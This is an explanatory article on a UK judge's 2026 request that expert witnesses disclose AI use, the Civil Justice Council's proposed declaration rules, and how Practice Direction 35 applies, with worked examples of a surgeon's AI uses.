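# A UK judge's call for expert witnesses to disclose their use of AI

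## What the judge said, and what experts already owe the court

An expert witness is a specialist, such as a surgeon or an accountant, who gives a court an opinion on a question the judge lacks the training to answer alone. In the civil courts of England and Wales, one party usually hires and pays the expert through a lawyer, the instructing solicitor, but the expert's first duty is to the court. In November 2026 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, asked expert witnesses to start disclosing when artificial intelligence has shaped their evidence. No civil procedure rule mentions this kind of disclosure, but a working group of the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the public body that advises on the civil justice system, had recommended it about a week earlier.

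The tools at issue are mainly generative AI, which the Civil Justice Council working group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), describes as AI that produces text, images or video from a user's prompts. A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, which composes an answer piece by piece, using patterns in its training text to pick a likely continuation of the prompt and the answer so far. A likely continuation can be false, so an expert who asks for the literature on a rare injury may get a reference with credible authors, a real journal and a page number for an article that does not exist. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations, and the best-known examples in law are made-up case citations in lawyers' written arguments. The interim report adds that these models also reflect errors and biases in their training data, which can be harder to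 spot than a fake reference.

### The speech at Church House

Smith gave the keynote address at the Bond Solon Expert Witness Conference at Church House, Westminster, on 6 November 2026. Bond Solon trains expert witnesses, and its conference is the largest gathering of them in the UK, according to the Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026). More than 750 experts attended in 2025, and 500 had registered for 2026 when that notice appeared. The Law Society Gazette, the solicitors' trade paper, reported the speech the next day, and Jacqueline So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026) relayed the Gazette's extracts to Canadian lawyers.

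So describes Smith as interim deputy president of the High Court's business and property division. She also helped to shape the recommendation she was speaking about. The project's official page, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists her as deputy chair of the working group, under Lord Justice Birss. She is open to courts using AI themselves. Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reported that she told a London conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for AI in deciding simple cases such as parking disputes.

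She asked experts not to wait for a rule before being open with the court and their solicitors about any use of AI that might "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" what they tell the court. She warned that an expert who failed to disclose such use properly could face searching questions from the other side's barrister in cross-examination.

The word "indirectly" is broad. On a natural reading, Smith's request covers a property valuer who asks a chatbot which recent sales to compare, looks up those sales and then writes the whole report unaided. None of the chatbot's text reaches the judge, but the chatbot has influenced which sales the valuer considered, and so perhaps the valuation.

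The warning about cross-examination reflects how trials work. If a barrister learns during cross-examination that a chatbot drafted the central passage of an expert's report, the barrister can attack the passage and also ask why the expert didn't disclose this. Even if the passage is sound, the judge may lose confidence in the expert for not disclosing it. An expert who disclosed the use of AI in the report would at least avoid the challenge about nondisclosure.

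Smith's practical concerns were that experts may supervise AI tools poorly, have too little training in them or misunderstand what they can do. She pointed to a 2026 family case, *Cornwall Council v M*, in which a social worker's use of Microsoft Copilot reduced the weight the judge could give her evidence. Her main concern, which she called more philosophical, was "the erosion of independent judgment", with experts outsourcing their opinions to an AI agent. An expert can address much of the practical risk by checking every reference and calculation, but this does less to protect independent judgment. They could verify every line of an AI draft, find nothing wrong and sign it without forming their own opinion.

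The subject had come up at the same conference a year earlier, when Mr Justice Waksman, the head of the Technology and Construction Court, responded to a survey in which one expert described a solicitor who insisted on supplying a draft report written by AI. The Law Society Gazette quoted Waksman calling this "a gross breach of duty on the part of the solicitor". He was also troubled that 14% of the experts surveyed would have accepted instructions on those terms. *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, records that 89% in the same survey wanted specific guidance on AI for expert witnesses.

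### Why courts hear experts, and whom experts serve

English judges have looked outside the law for help for centuries. Scottish Law Reports' *evaluating the expert witness in the modern legal landscape* quotes a sixteenth-century judge named Saunders, who said that when a case raises matters of another science, the courts commonly turn to that science for help. Before then, people with the relevant knowledge sat on the jury.

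A witness of fact tells the court what they saw, heard or did, and leaves the conclusions to the judge. Experts are an exception because they may give opinions. In *Expert Witnesses*, a speech to the Expert Witness Institute, Birss (2025) traced the exception to *Folkes v Chadd*, a 1782 case about the silting up of the harbour at Wells-next-the-Sea in Norfolk. Lord Mansfield let the engineer John Smeaton give his opinion on the silting, though Smeaton was not himself vouching for the facts on which he based it. Birss said that no other sort of evidence is useful on a scientific question of that kind.

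That permission has always carried the condition that the court can see the facts beneath the opinion. In *R v Turner* (1975), Lord Justice Lawton added that it is wrong to leave the other side to bring out those facts by cross-examination. Birss said this matters because a judge given only a conclusion can accept or reject it but cannot evaluate it, and might as well hand the decision to the expert. Judges already depend on experts more than on other witnesses because, without the expert's training, they struggle even to tell which facts are relevant.

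That dependence is risky because the party that hires an expert wants to win and is unlikely to keep paying for an opinion that damages its case. The Civil Procedure Rules (CPR), which govern civil cases in England and Wales, address this risk in several ways. Rule 35.1 restricts expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. A judge can also direct the parties to share a single joint expert. If so, under rule 35.8 in *Part 35 Experts and Assessors* (2017), each party that sends the expert instructions must copy them to the others, and the court may cap the expert's fee.

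The central safeguard is rule 35.3, which requires experts to help the court on matters within their expertise and places this duty above any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Experts still owe their clients competent work, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a client can sue an expert whose work falls short.

The modern form of the duty comes mainly from *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 case in which insurers accused a ship's owners of deliberately having it run aground and burned. Mr Justice Cresswell thought some of the experts had misunderstood their role, which had helped lengthen the trial, and he set out seven principles for expert witnesses. *Expert Witnesses*, an article from the Chartered Institution of Civil Engineering Surveyors, notes that Part 35 and its practice direction largely reflect these principles. The first is that expert evidence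 should be, "and should be seen to be", the expert's own independent work, uninfluenced in form or content by the demands of litigation.

Cresswell was concerned about experts who favour the side that pays them. The same concern lies behind the test of independence in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), which is whether the expert would give the same opinion if the other party gave the same instructions. This test is poorly suited to AI, because a chatbot might give the same answer to either side's expert, so an expert who copied it out could pass. The opinion may be impartial, but it would fail the other half of Cresswell's principle, that the evidence must be the expert's own product.

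### What an expert's report must already contain

Practice Direction 35 (PD 35), the text that supplements Part 35 with detailed requirements, turns the duty into a checklist. In the version that the Ministry of Justice publishes, updated on 1 October 2023, an expert must address the report to the court and not to the client. Under paragraph 3.2 the report must:

1. give the expert's qualifications;
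2. give details of any literature or other material on which the expert relied in making it;
3. set out the substance of the facts and instructions that are material to the opinions or form their basis;
4. make clear which of the stated facts the expert knows first-hand;
5. identify who carried out any examination, measurement, test or experiment that the expert used, with that person's qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised any test or experiment;
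6. summarise the range of opinion, where there is one, and give reasons for the expert's own view;
7. summarise the conclusions;
8. state any qualification without which the expert cannot give the opinion;
9. include a statement that the expert understands the duty to the court and has complied with it, and is aware of Part 35, PD 35 and the 2014 guidance.

The expert then signs a statement of truth, confirming that the report separates what they know first-hand from what they do not, and that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions". They also acknowledge that anyone who makes a false statement in such a document without honestly believing it may face proceedings for contempt of court. Other paragraphs require experts to consider facts that count against their opinion, to say when a question is outside their field, and to tell all the parties without delay if they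 change their mind on anything material.

Paragraph 5 is particularly relevant to Smith's warning. It bars the other side from cross-examining an expert on the contents of their instructions unless the party that gave the instructions consents, or the court has reasonable grounds to think the report's summary of them is inaccurate or incomplete. This protects what the solicitor told the expert but does not, on its face, cover what the expert typed into a chatbot, so a barrister needs no special permission under that paragraph to ask about the expert's own prompts. The position is less clear where the solicitor supplied AI-written material along with the instructions, as in the incident that angered Waksman.

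### Whether the call binds anyone

In the headline and opening sentence of So's article, the judge "instructs" experts. In the next paragraph she encourages them, and the Gazette's own headline used "urges". The milder verbs are accurate. "Instructs" is also a poor choice because, in legal English, solicitors instruct experts.

A judge can impose obligations on an expert by making an order in a case, and PD 35 requires the party that engaged the expert to serve a copy of the order on them. A judge's ruling on a point of law can also bind lower courts in later cases. Smith's speech at Church House was not part of a case, so it contained no order or binding ruling. Smith also cannot make rules by giving a speech, either as a High Court judge or as deputy chair of a CJC working group. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee makes the rules. Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English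 litigation* explains that the CJC advises the committee, the Lord Chancellor and the judiciary. The working group asked the committee for a new practice direction in its final report, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Until one is in force, an expert breaches no obligation merely by ignoring the speech.

The 2014 guidance has less authority than a rule but more than a speech. PD 35 expects experts to have regard to it, and every report has to confirm that its author is aware of it, so a court can fairly ask why an expert departed from it. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) comes from a professional body and has no such basis in the rules. Smith's speech has none either, but it has some practical force because she and her colleagues decide how much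 weight expert evidence deserves. An expert who hides a significant use of AI after November 2026 will find it harder to argue that nobody thought it mattered.

### Whether PD 35 already requires some disclosure

Smith did not present her request as a new burden. She told the conference that AI has not changed experts' duties and will not change them, and she listed transparency among those duties, beside independence, objectivity and professional competence. If she is right, some experts who say nothing about AI may already be in breach. The word "transparency" appears nowhere in PD 35, however, and neither does "artificial intelligence", so the case has to rest on more general language. It can run like this:

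1. A report must give details of any literature or other material on which the expert relied.
2. What an AI system produces is material. A chatbot's summary of 4,000 pages of medical records is a document with contents, just as a junior colleague's summary would be.
3. An expert who forms an opinion from that summary, without reading the records, has relied on it.
4. The report must therefore give details of the summary. Its origin is one of those details, because a reader cannot judge how far to trust a summary without knowing who or what wrote it.

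The first step is the text of paragraph 3.2(2). The second is open to challenge because "material", coming straight after "literature", may mean the sources an opinion draws on, such as articles, records and data, and not the equipment an expert works with. Experts don't list their word processor or search engine. This objection answers a demand to name every tool, but it is weak in the example, where the expert took the facts from the chatbot's text and so used that text as a source.

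Step three fails for a careful expert. If a doctor uses the summary to find the important entries, then reads those entries and reasons from them, the doctor has relied on the records, and listing them arguably satisfies paragraph 3.2(2). This exception covers only experts who went back to the originals and did not also rely on the summary to assume that the other pages held nothing important.

That last point is close to a distinction Birss made in June 2025. He said experts need not disclose that they used technology to find potentially relevant documents in the other side's disclosure, just as they would not explain that they ran a word search. But if an expert claims that these are the only important documents in the collection, the claim depends on how the search worked, and the expert would have to disclose the method. Birss called this a statement of the obvious. His remarks were also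 made in a speech and are no more binding than Smith's, but they support reading the existing duty to mean that whether experts must disclose their use of AI depends on the part it played in their reasoning.

Step four is the least secure because PD 35 does not define "details". An expert could list "a summary of the claimant's medical records" and claim to have complied. That answer fits poorly with the requirement's purpose, since Lawton's point was that the other side should not have to extract the basis of an opinion by cross-examination. But an expert could resist an argument from purpose more easily than an express rule.

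Other parts of PD 35 only partly address the use of AI. Paragraph 3.2(5), on who carried out a test, seems to cover an AI system that measures a tumour on a scan, but it requires the qualifications of "that person", and an expert might reasonably name the radiographer who ran the software. In the statement of truth, experts confirm that the opinions they express are their true professional opinions. That confirmation is false if a chatbot reached the opinion and the expert never formed it, even if the report discloses the chatbot. The statement therefore forbids outsourcing the opinion, but it does not require disclosure from an expert who used AI and then reached the same view independently.

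Those who think PD 35 does not yet require disclosure have two broader arguments. One is that the CJC would not have recommended a declaration if the duty already existed. Kennedys observed that Part 35 contains no specific guidance for experts on AI, and the working group evidently thought something was missing. The recommendation shows that the present text is unclear, but it is weak evidence that the text requires no disclosure, because rule-makers often spell out a duty that careful practitioners already recognise. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the declaration is meant to let opponents and the court scrutinise and test the expert's evidence effectively, which has been much the aim of the law on expert evidence since long before computers.

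The other argument is that experts should be treated like lawyers. Under guidance issued to judges in October 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quotes in its interim report, a lawyer who uses AI responsibly need not mention it, subject to context. Birss's account of expert evidence gives a reason to treat experts differently. A judge can look up a case that a barrister cites and decide whether it supports the argument, but may have no means of telling whether an engineer's account of metal fatigue is sound, and so needs to know what it is based on.

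PD 35 probably requires disclosure where AI output forms part of the basis of an opinion and the expert has not replaced it with sources they examined themselves, but probably not where AI only helped to find documents that the expert then read, or tidied the wording of a view the expert already held. Smith's phrase "directly or even indirectly" also covers the valuer whose comparisons began with a chatbot's suggestions. Smith is asking that valuer for more than the current rules clearly require, and a valuer who does not disclose is more likely to face an uncomfortable cross-examination than a finding of breach.

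## The Civil Justice Council's recommendation and how it changed

The declaration that Smith asked experts to anticipate came out of a project on lawyers' use of AI. At its annual strategy meeting in January 2025, the Civil Justice Council agreed to set up a working group on how legal representatives use AI to prepare court documents, and whether the courts need rules for it. The terms of reference listed expert reports among those documents, along with witness statements and pleadings (the documents in which each side sets out its case). But the terms covered only lawyers' use of AI, so the group could have proposed a rule for a solicitor who had a chatbot draft an expert's report, but not for an expert who did so without a lawyer's involvement.

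The group asked for and received wider terms of reference. As set out in the Civil Justice Council's interim report, they cover the use of AI "by legal representatives and experts" in preparing expert reports. Without that change, the group would have had no power to recommend a duty for experts.

The council's page lists eight members of the group, none of whom represented expert witnesses. Birss and Smith led it, and four others came from the council itself: John Cuss, a solicitor; John Sorabji, a barrister; Sue Prince, a professor who sits as a lay representative; and Dan Hoadley, who covers digital technology. Shobana Iyer represented the Bar Council, the professional body for barristers, and Lisa McClory represented the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors.

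The interim report also covers experts only briefly, with two numbered paragraphs on them and twenty on witness statements. The Expert Witness Institute, a membership body for experts, announced the consultation in Mosby's *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, which described the consultation's focus as the use of AI by legal representatives.

### The existing approach to lawyers

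Lawyers were the obvious place to start because they had caused the best-known problems with AI. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 High Court case, lawyers had put false citations before the court. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, said in her judgment that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and that lawyers must use it under proper oversight and within a regulatory framework. She also said that when a lawyer presents invented material, a court can already rebuke the lawyer publicly, make them pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings.

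The October 2025 guidance for judges likewise relies on lawyers' responsibility for whatever they put before the court. Lawyers need not ordinarily mention responsible AI use, but a judge may still ask them to confirm that they checked any research or citations that came from a chatbot. The existing system therefore already made lawyers responsible for AI errors and had plenty of sanctions, and the working group had to decide whether experts needed something more.

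### The February 2026 proposal

The group published its interim report on 17 February 2026 and invited responses. In paragraph 8.1 it cited the 2025 Bond Solon survey, in which a fifth of the 525 experts said they had used AI in their expert witness work. The group found it difficult to see why experts should necessarily have to disclose using AI as a research tool or to extract material from a very large set of documents. It thought that in other circumstances a failure to disclose could put false evidence before the court, citing the American case *Kohls v Ellison* as an example. It also saw a risk to the "level playing field between experts".

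The interim report does not explain the last point, but the group may have had in mind a case like this one. Two accountants value the same company and reach different figures. One had an AI model read 10,000 invoices, while the other sampled 200 by hand. If the first accountant's report does not mention the model, the second cannot tell whether they disagree about accounting or the software misread some invoices. The first accountant can still see how the second one worked.

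In paragraph 8.2, the group then proposed a duty much wider than this reasoning supports. Experts would have to name their AI tools and explain every use that wasn't administrative. Administrative use was the group's term for help that generates no substantive content, such as transcription, spell-checking and formatting. Its examples did not include research or document extraction. A surgeon who used an AI search tool to find six journal articles, and then read them all, would probably have had to explain the search and name the tool, although the group had just doubted whether anyone needed to know.

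The group wanted to put the duty in paragraph 3.3 of PD 35, which sets the wording of the expert's statement of truth. Under the version in its consultation questions, experts would confirm in that statement that their report identified and explained any AI they had used. An expert who signed the statement knowing that the report left out their use of AI would have risked contempt proceedings.

The group was less sure about naming tools than paragraph 8.2 suggests. Later in the interim report, the group asked whether any of its proposed declarations should always identify the tool. Naming the tool could help show that the software was recognised and trusted. But it could also suggest that responsibility for the content had moved from the lawyer to the software, which the group did not want.

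### What the consultation changed

The law firm CMS says the consultation closed in April 2026. Another firm, Reed Smith, dates the group's update on the responses to 30 June, but Local Government Lawyer dates it to July. Respondents strongly agreed that lawyers' existing professional duties were enough for pleadings and written arguments. Weightmans said in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) that the update should reassure insurers and lawyers who were building AI into their work.

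Respondents worried more about evidence. Some feared that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence" it in ways nobody would notice straight away. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes the group's reply that many of these concerns overlap with existing principles on how parties prepare and test evidence. The group said it would have to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination already gave enough protection. For experts, though, it was already moving towards "proportionate transparency", and the word "proportionate" suggested that it might drop a duty to explain every use.

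Some respondents, including the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, would have accepted the February version. According to Legal Futures, the association agreed that experts should confirm in the statement of truth that they had identified and explained any AI they used. Its members act for injured people and depend heavily on medical experts. They would have had to find experts willing to sign the longer statement, so the association's support is some evidence that the wider duty was workable.

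The final report came out at the end of October 2026 with 15 recommendations. One calls for a declaration if AI has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of an expert's report. The declaration must give enough detail for the evidence to be "scrutinised and tested effectively by opposing parties and the court", according to Legal Futures.

| | February 2026 proposal | October 2026 recommendation |
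|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Any use of AI except administrative use | AI generated or influenced the report's substantive content |
| What the expert must provide | An explanation of the use | Enough information for the other side and the court to test the evidence |
| Naming the tool | Always | Only exceptionally, as Smith described it in November |
| Where the duty would appear | The statement of truth in PD 35 | A declaration added by amending the CPR, with revised guidance for experts |

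The most important change is to when the duty applies. In February it depended on what the expert did, so an expert could have complied by keeping a list of every AI tool and what it was for. The October version applies only if AI affected what the report says. It is probably narrower and better fits the group's original doubt about research tools, but it is harder to apply because experts must judge how far a tool influenced their own thinking. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what "influencing" means in the matching declaration for witnesses of fact, since even routine preparation and research might count.

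The group's general approach explains much of the change. It recommended "functional" and "risk-based" rules, under which a duty depends on what AI did to a document and what harm could follow. When it explained the declaration for witnesses of fact, it said it was concerned with "the result of such use", not with the use itself or the tool. This approach gives little reason for a rule to cover harmless uses or to require a product name every time.

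A tool's name often gives an opponent little idea of how the expert used it. Two experts could name the same chatbot when one had used it to check arithmetic and the other to write the conclusions. The name matters more when the tool is specialised and has a known error rate, such as software that measures tumours on scans, and Smith's "exceptionally" allows for such cases.

### Why witnesses, experts and lawyers would have different duties

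Under the final recommendations, witnesses of fact would declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI to generate or influence the substance of their evidence, provided that they disclosed it. Lawyers would not have to declare anything about their pleadings or written arguments. The interim report gives the underlying principle that a declaration is essentially for cases in which someone has used AI to generate evidence that the court is asked to rely on.

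The rule for witnesses of fact is the strictest because a court wants their memory, as far as possible in their own words. Practice Direction 32, on written evidence, already asks for this where practicable. Suppose a driver tells a solicitor that the light was "amber, I think, or just turning". An AI tool asked to tidy the statement might write that the light was amber. That would remove the driver's doubt, and the judge might never learn of it. The interim report warns that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless there is a requirement to keep notes or a recording of the interview with the witness. Without such a record, there would be nothing to compare the statement with. Before the group started work, the *White Book*, the main practitioners' commentary on the civil rules, said that the emphasis on a witness's own words generally appears to rule out using generative AI to draft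 statements.

This declaration also changed between February and October. The group had first proposed that lawyers certify that nobody had used AI to generate the content of a statement for trial, even by rephrasing what the witness said. The final version puts the declaration in the witness's statement. Lawyers who prepare and sign a statement themselves, for example to explain why their side missed a deadline, would have no new duty unless they were giving evidence as witnesses of fact. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the declaration would not stop anyone from using a particular AI tool. A witness could still dictate a statement to transcription software, for instance.

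Experts differ from witnesses of fact because the court wants their reasoning, and much specialist reasoning already depends on machines. An engineer might use a machine-learning model to estimate how fast a crack grew in a bridge. If experts had to make the same declaration as witnesses of fact, the engineer could not use that estimate, even if it was the best evidence available. The working group accepted in February that expert evidence "may properly include AI generated material", as long as the expert identifies and explains the use. It said disclosure was needed for transparency and a level playing field, and it kept both reasons in the final report.

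For lawyers, the group relied on professional responsibility rather than a declaration of AI use. A named lawyer answers for each document, and regulators and judges can punish a lawyer who misleads the court. The interim report also says that AI is becoming so common in legal software that people may soon struggle to say when they have used it, and the group feared that a declaration would only lead to more questions and delay.

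That practical reason also applies to experts. Accounting packages and medical imaging systems contain AI too, and an expert may not know which features use it. Professional regulation doesn't clearly distinguish the two groups either, because many experts also answer to professional bodies, as the interim report acknowledges. The better reason for treating them differently is that an expert's work is harder for both the judge and the other side to check. An opposing lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. The other side may need its own engineer to find a faulty AI step in an engineer's calculation, and that engineer must first know the step is there.

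The recommended declaration depends on whether AI shaped the report, so on its face it would apply no matter who used the AI. If a solicitor sends an expert a draft written by a chatbot, as in the incident that angered Waksman, and the expert keeps part of it, the expert would have to declare this. Experts therefore have good reason to ask where a draft came from, since they can't declare AI use they don't know about.

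### What the group rejected

The group decided against requiring lawyers to declare any use of AI in pleadings and arguments. It also rejected a general duty for lawyers to name the AI tools they use.

The group did not recommend requiring the court's permission before an expert uses AI. In February it had leaned towards a rule on such applications, noting that parties could already apply but believing that an express provision might help. Each application takes up a judge's time and the parties' money, and an expert may not know at the start of a case which tools will be useful. With a declaration, the expert can do the work first and explain it afterwards.

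The group could also have left the rules for experts as they were and relied on cross-examination. That would have been the simplest choice, but a barrister who has no hint that an expert used AI may not think to ask about it. Many experts also never face cross-examination, because most civil claims settle before trial, and in small claims and fast-track cases rule 35.5 keeps experts from attending the hearing unless justice requires it. In those cases the other side and the judge usually have only the written report, so it has to include anything they need to know about the expert's use of AI.

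The group's terms of reference did not cover people who bring or defend claims without a lawyer. These people increasingly use chatbots to write their documents, and no professional regulator oversees them. So many respondents raised the matter that the group asked the council and the rule committee to deal with it urgently. This omission matters less for expert evidence, because PD 35 applies to experts whether or not the party who hired them has a lawyer.

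### From recommendation to binding rule

The next decision belongs to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which can adopt the recommendation, change it or leave it alone.

If the committee agrees, there will have to be a new practice direction on AI and changes to both the rules on expert evidence and the 2014 guidance for instructing experts. The practice direction would deal mostly with lawyers. It would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy and responsibility, give guidance on sanctions for misuse and cover the preparation of witness statements. It might also cover disclosure, the stage at which each side shows the other its relevant documents, but a separate working group is already reviewing the disclosure rules.

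Press accounts differ on where the expert declaration would go. Carolino reports that the group wants to amend the CPR to add it, and to revise the guidance for experts as well. So writes that the council wants the rule built into the 2014 guidance. Carolino's account is more likely to be right, since the group proposed in February to amend PD 35. If PD 35 required the declaration, a report without one would be defective, and a judge could order the expert to correct it or stop the party from relying on it. If the requirement appeared only in the guidance, an expert who left the declaration out would need to explain why but would not have broken a rule.

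An amendment to the rules needs the approval of the Lord Chancellor, the government minister responsible for the courts, and then goes before Parliament as a statutory instrument. A quicker route is a practice direction, which the Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge, makes with the Lord Chancellor's approval. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls and chair of the council when the final report came out, praised its approach as proportionate. Birss is due to succeed him, according to Legal Futures, and could then make the practice direction that his own working group recommended. The recommendation has powerful supporters, but the committee may still change its wording. The 2014 guidance may be the easiest text to update, because the council produced it.

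None of these changes had taken effect by early December 2026. Amendments to the civil rules usually come into force in April or October, so April 2027 is probably the earliest date for a binding duty, and October is more realistic if the committee consults on a draft. Many reports experts are signing now will not reach trial until after that. A new duty would probably not apply to a report already served, but an expert who had to update the report before trial might then have to declare how AI had shaped it.

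## Which uses of AI would have to be disclosed

Until the rule committee settles a text, experts can look to three wordings: the working group's February 2026 proposal, its October recommendation and Smith's words at Church House. All three would require experts to disclose that a chatbot drafted an opinion, but not that they used AI to correct spelling. They differ on many of the uses between these two, including searching for literature and asking for criticism.

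### The three wordings compared

In February the group proposed that experts explain any use of AI "other than for transcription (or other administrative uses)". The Civil Justice Council's interim report defined administrative use as the use of AI that merely corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, helps with formatting or works as accessibility software, and "otherwise does not generate substantive content". A grammar checker that also rewrites an argument would therefore not be exempt. Experts would have had to explain every use outside the exemption, even if it did not affect the report.

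The October recommendation, as Local Government Lawyer describes it, calls for a declaration where AI "has generated or influenced the substantive content" of an expert report. "Generated" covers words, figures and images that an AI system produced. "Influenced" adds material that the expert wrote but AI helped to shape. Without "influenced", an expert could have a chatbot write an opinion, reword it and declare nothing. The past tense also means that a use that had no effect on the report needs no declaration.

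In the extract that So relays, Smith's request covers AI that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" an expert's "evidence". The word "may" covers experts who are unsure whether AI affected their views, whereas under the October wording they decide that for themselves. "Indirectly" covers a valuer who let a chatbot suggest which sales to compare. "Evidence" is broader than "report", because experts also answer written questions from the other side, sign joint statements after meeting the opposing expert, and speak in court. An expert who rehearsed for cross-examination with a chatbot would fall within Smith's words but might have nothing to declare under the October recommendation, which is about the report.

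The judge was giving advice in a speech, though, so her exact wording matters less than it would in a statute. She left out the word "substantive", but she is very unlikely to have wanted experts to disclose minor uses such as correcting punctuation. In the same speech she told experts to use AI "where necessary, transparently", which implies that some uses need no disclosure.

### Whether AI must have influenced a significant part of the report

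Press accounts of the October recommendation differ on how much use of AI would trigger the rule, which could determine whether experts must disclose in many cases. According to So, the rule would apply if AI had produced or informed "a significant chunk" of a report. Local Government Lawyer, Legal Futures and Carolino give no such threshold.

The version without a threshold is more likely to be right. Legal Futures quotes the working group's phrase for witnesses of fact, "generated or influenced its substantive content", and says that experts would make a similar declaration. Smith's published remarks contain no threshold either. So's article uses similar language about the *Cornwall* case, where the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the social worker's report, and that finding may have been confused with the proposed disclosure rule.

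A threshold based on quantity would also work badly. The most important part of a surgeon's 60-page report may be one sentence, such as a prediction that the claimant will never work as a roofer again. If a chatbot supplied only that sentence, it may still have supplied most of the report's value to the claimant. The word "substantive" already excludes trivial uses, based on the kind of content AI affected rather than the amount.

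### A surgeon who uses AI eight times

Suppose a solicitor asks a surgeon to report on a roofer who fell from a ladder and has a torn shoulder tendon. The main dispute is whether the fall or years of wear tore the tendon. The surgeon uses AI for eight tasks. Nobody has yet had to apply the October wording, so the answers below are interpretations of the text.

| Use of AI | February proposal | October recommendation | Smith's request |
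|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the surgeon's dictation | No disclosure | None, unless the tool changed the content | None, unless it may have changed the content |
| Correcting grammar | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Rewording a paragraph | Probably disclose | Disclose if the meaning or emphasis changed | Disclose if either may have changed |
| Summarising 2,000 pages of records | Disclose | Disclose in most cases | Disclose |
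| Finding literature | Probably disclose | Unclear | Disclose |
| Suggesting objections to a draft opinion | Disclose | Disclose if the report changed as a result | Probably disclose |
| Drafting the opinion | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Measuring a scan with a specialised model | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |

The interim report is concerned with AI systems that perform tasks said to require intelligence, "particularly" generative AI, so it also covers systems that write no prose, such as the model that measures a tear on the scan. If the model measures the tear at 32 millimetres and the surgeon reports that figure, AI has generated part of the substantive content. Even if the surgeon checks the measurement by hand, which makes it more reliable, the figure still came from the model.

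Whether rewording by AI must be disclosed depends on whether it changes the meaning. The surgeon writes that the tear "is consistent with" the fall, which leaves room for other causes. A chatbot asked for plainer English changes this to "the fall caused the tear", which is easier to read but is a different medical opinion. The group recognised this danger with witnesses of fact. Its February declaration for trial statements would have treated "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence as ways of generating content. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) summarised the position as a bar on AI generating, editing or rephrasing any part of a witness statement. The February proposal probably covered all rewording of expert reports too, since it would be odd to call the same activity administrative when the author is a surgeon. Under the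 October recommendation, a tidier sentence with the same meaning needs no declaration. The surgeon can settle whether the meaning has changed by comparing the two versions.

The surgeon can't make such a comparison with the medical records without reading all 2,000 pages. Suppose the AI summary lists 40 entries about the shoulder. The surgeon looks up every one, finds them accurate and writes that the roofer had no shoulder trouble before the fall. That statement is wrong because the summary missed a GP's note of shoulder pain from two years earlier. Checking the entries therefore doesn't remove the AI's influence on the report, since the surgeon still relies on the summary being complete. A surgeon who then read the full records and worked from those would have a good case for not declaring the use of AI.

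The February and October tests differ most clearly on the request for objections. The surgeon drafts an opinion that the fall caused the tear and asks a chatbot for the best arguments against it. The chatbot replies that many older people have torn shoulder tendons without any symptoms. If the surgeon had already dealt with this and changes nothing, the February proposal would still have required an explanation, because asking for criticism isn't administrative, but the October recommendation probably would not. If the surgeon adds a paragraph on symptomless tears, AI has influenced the content and the surgeon must declare it. The surgeon can't know when asking the question whether it will need disclosing, so would be wise to keep a note of it.

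The case is harder if the surgeon was wavering and kept the opinion because the chatbot's objections looked so weak. Without the AI, the surgeon might have dropped or softened the opinion, but the draft and the final report are identical, so only the surgeon would know that the AI had influenced the decision. Smith's request plainly covers this surgeon, and the October recommendation arguably does too.

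### Research and extraction

The working group never explained why its February proposal covered the use of AI for research and extraction when the group doubted that experts should necessarily have to disclose either.

The cause may be how the group divided up uses of AI. Its consultation questions contrasted administrative uses with activity that generates "substantive text, images or videos". A search tool that returns a list of existing articles fits neither description. The group's members also recorded "different views" on whether AI legal research software should concern them at all, even where its results might end up in a lawyer's written argument.

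The group joined the condition "does not generate substantive content" to its list of administrative tasks with "and", which suggests that a tool must perform one of the listed tasks and also generate nothing of substance. The contradiction would disappear if the condition were the real definition of administrative use and the listed tasks were only examples. A bare literature search would then be administrative, and the surgeon wouldn't need to explain it. But extraction would often still not count as administrative, because an AI-written chronology of the roofer's treatment is new text.

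Under the October recommendation, whether to declare an AI search is better decided by what the surgeon went on to write. Suppose the surgeon uses AI to find six articles, reads them and explains why four are persuasive. The report's content comes from the articles and the surgeon's assessment of them, and the other side's expert can read the same articles. If the surgeon instead writes that no published study has linked a fall from that height to this kind of tear, the claim's reliability depends on the quality of the search. Birss made much the same distinction in 2025 between finding documents and claiming to have found all the important ones. On this view, the surgeon would declare the search in the second case but could leave it out in the first.

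On a stricter reading, the surgeon would have to disclose the search, because AI chose the six articles and a different six might have led to a different opinion. The word "influenced" allows this reading. But a search engine also chooses what its users see, and nobody expects experts to disclose which one they used. The case for disclosure is strongest if the surgeon had no other way to find the literature and read only what the AI tool offered. A surgeon who knows the field well enough to notice that a leading study is missing has relied on the tool much less.

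### The objection that "influenced" is too vague

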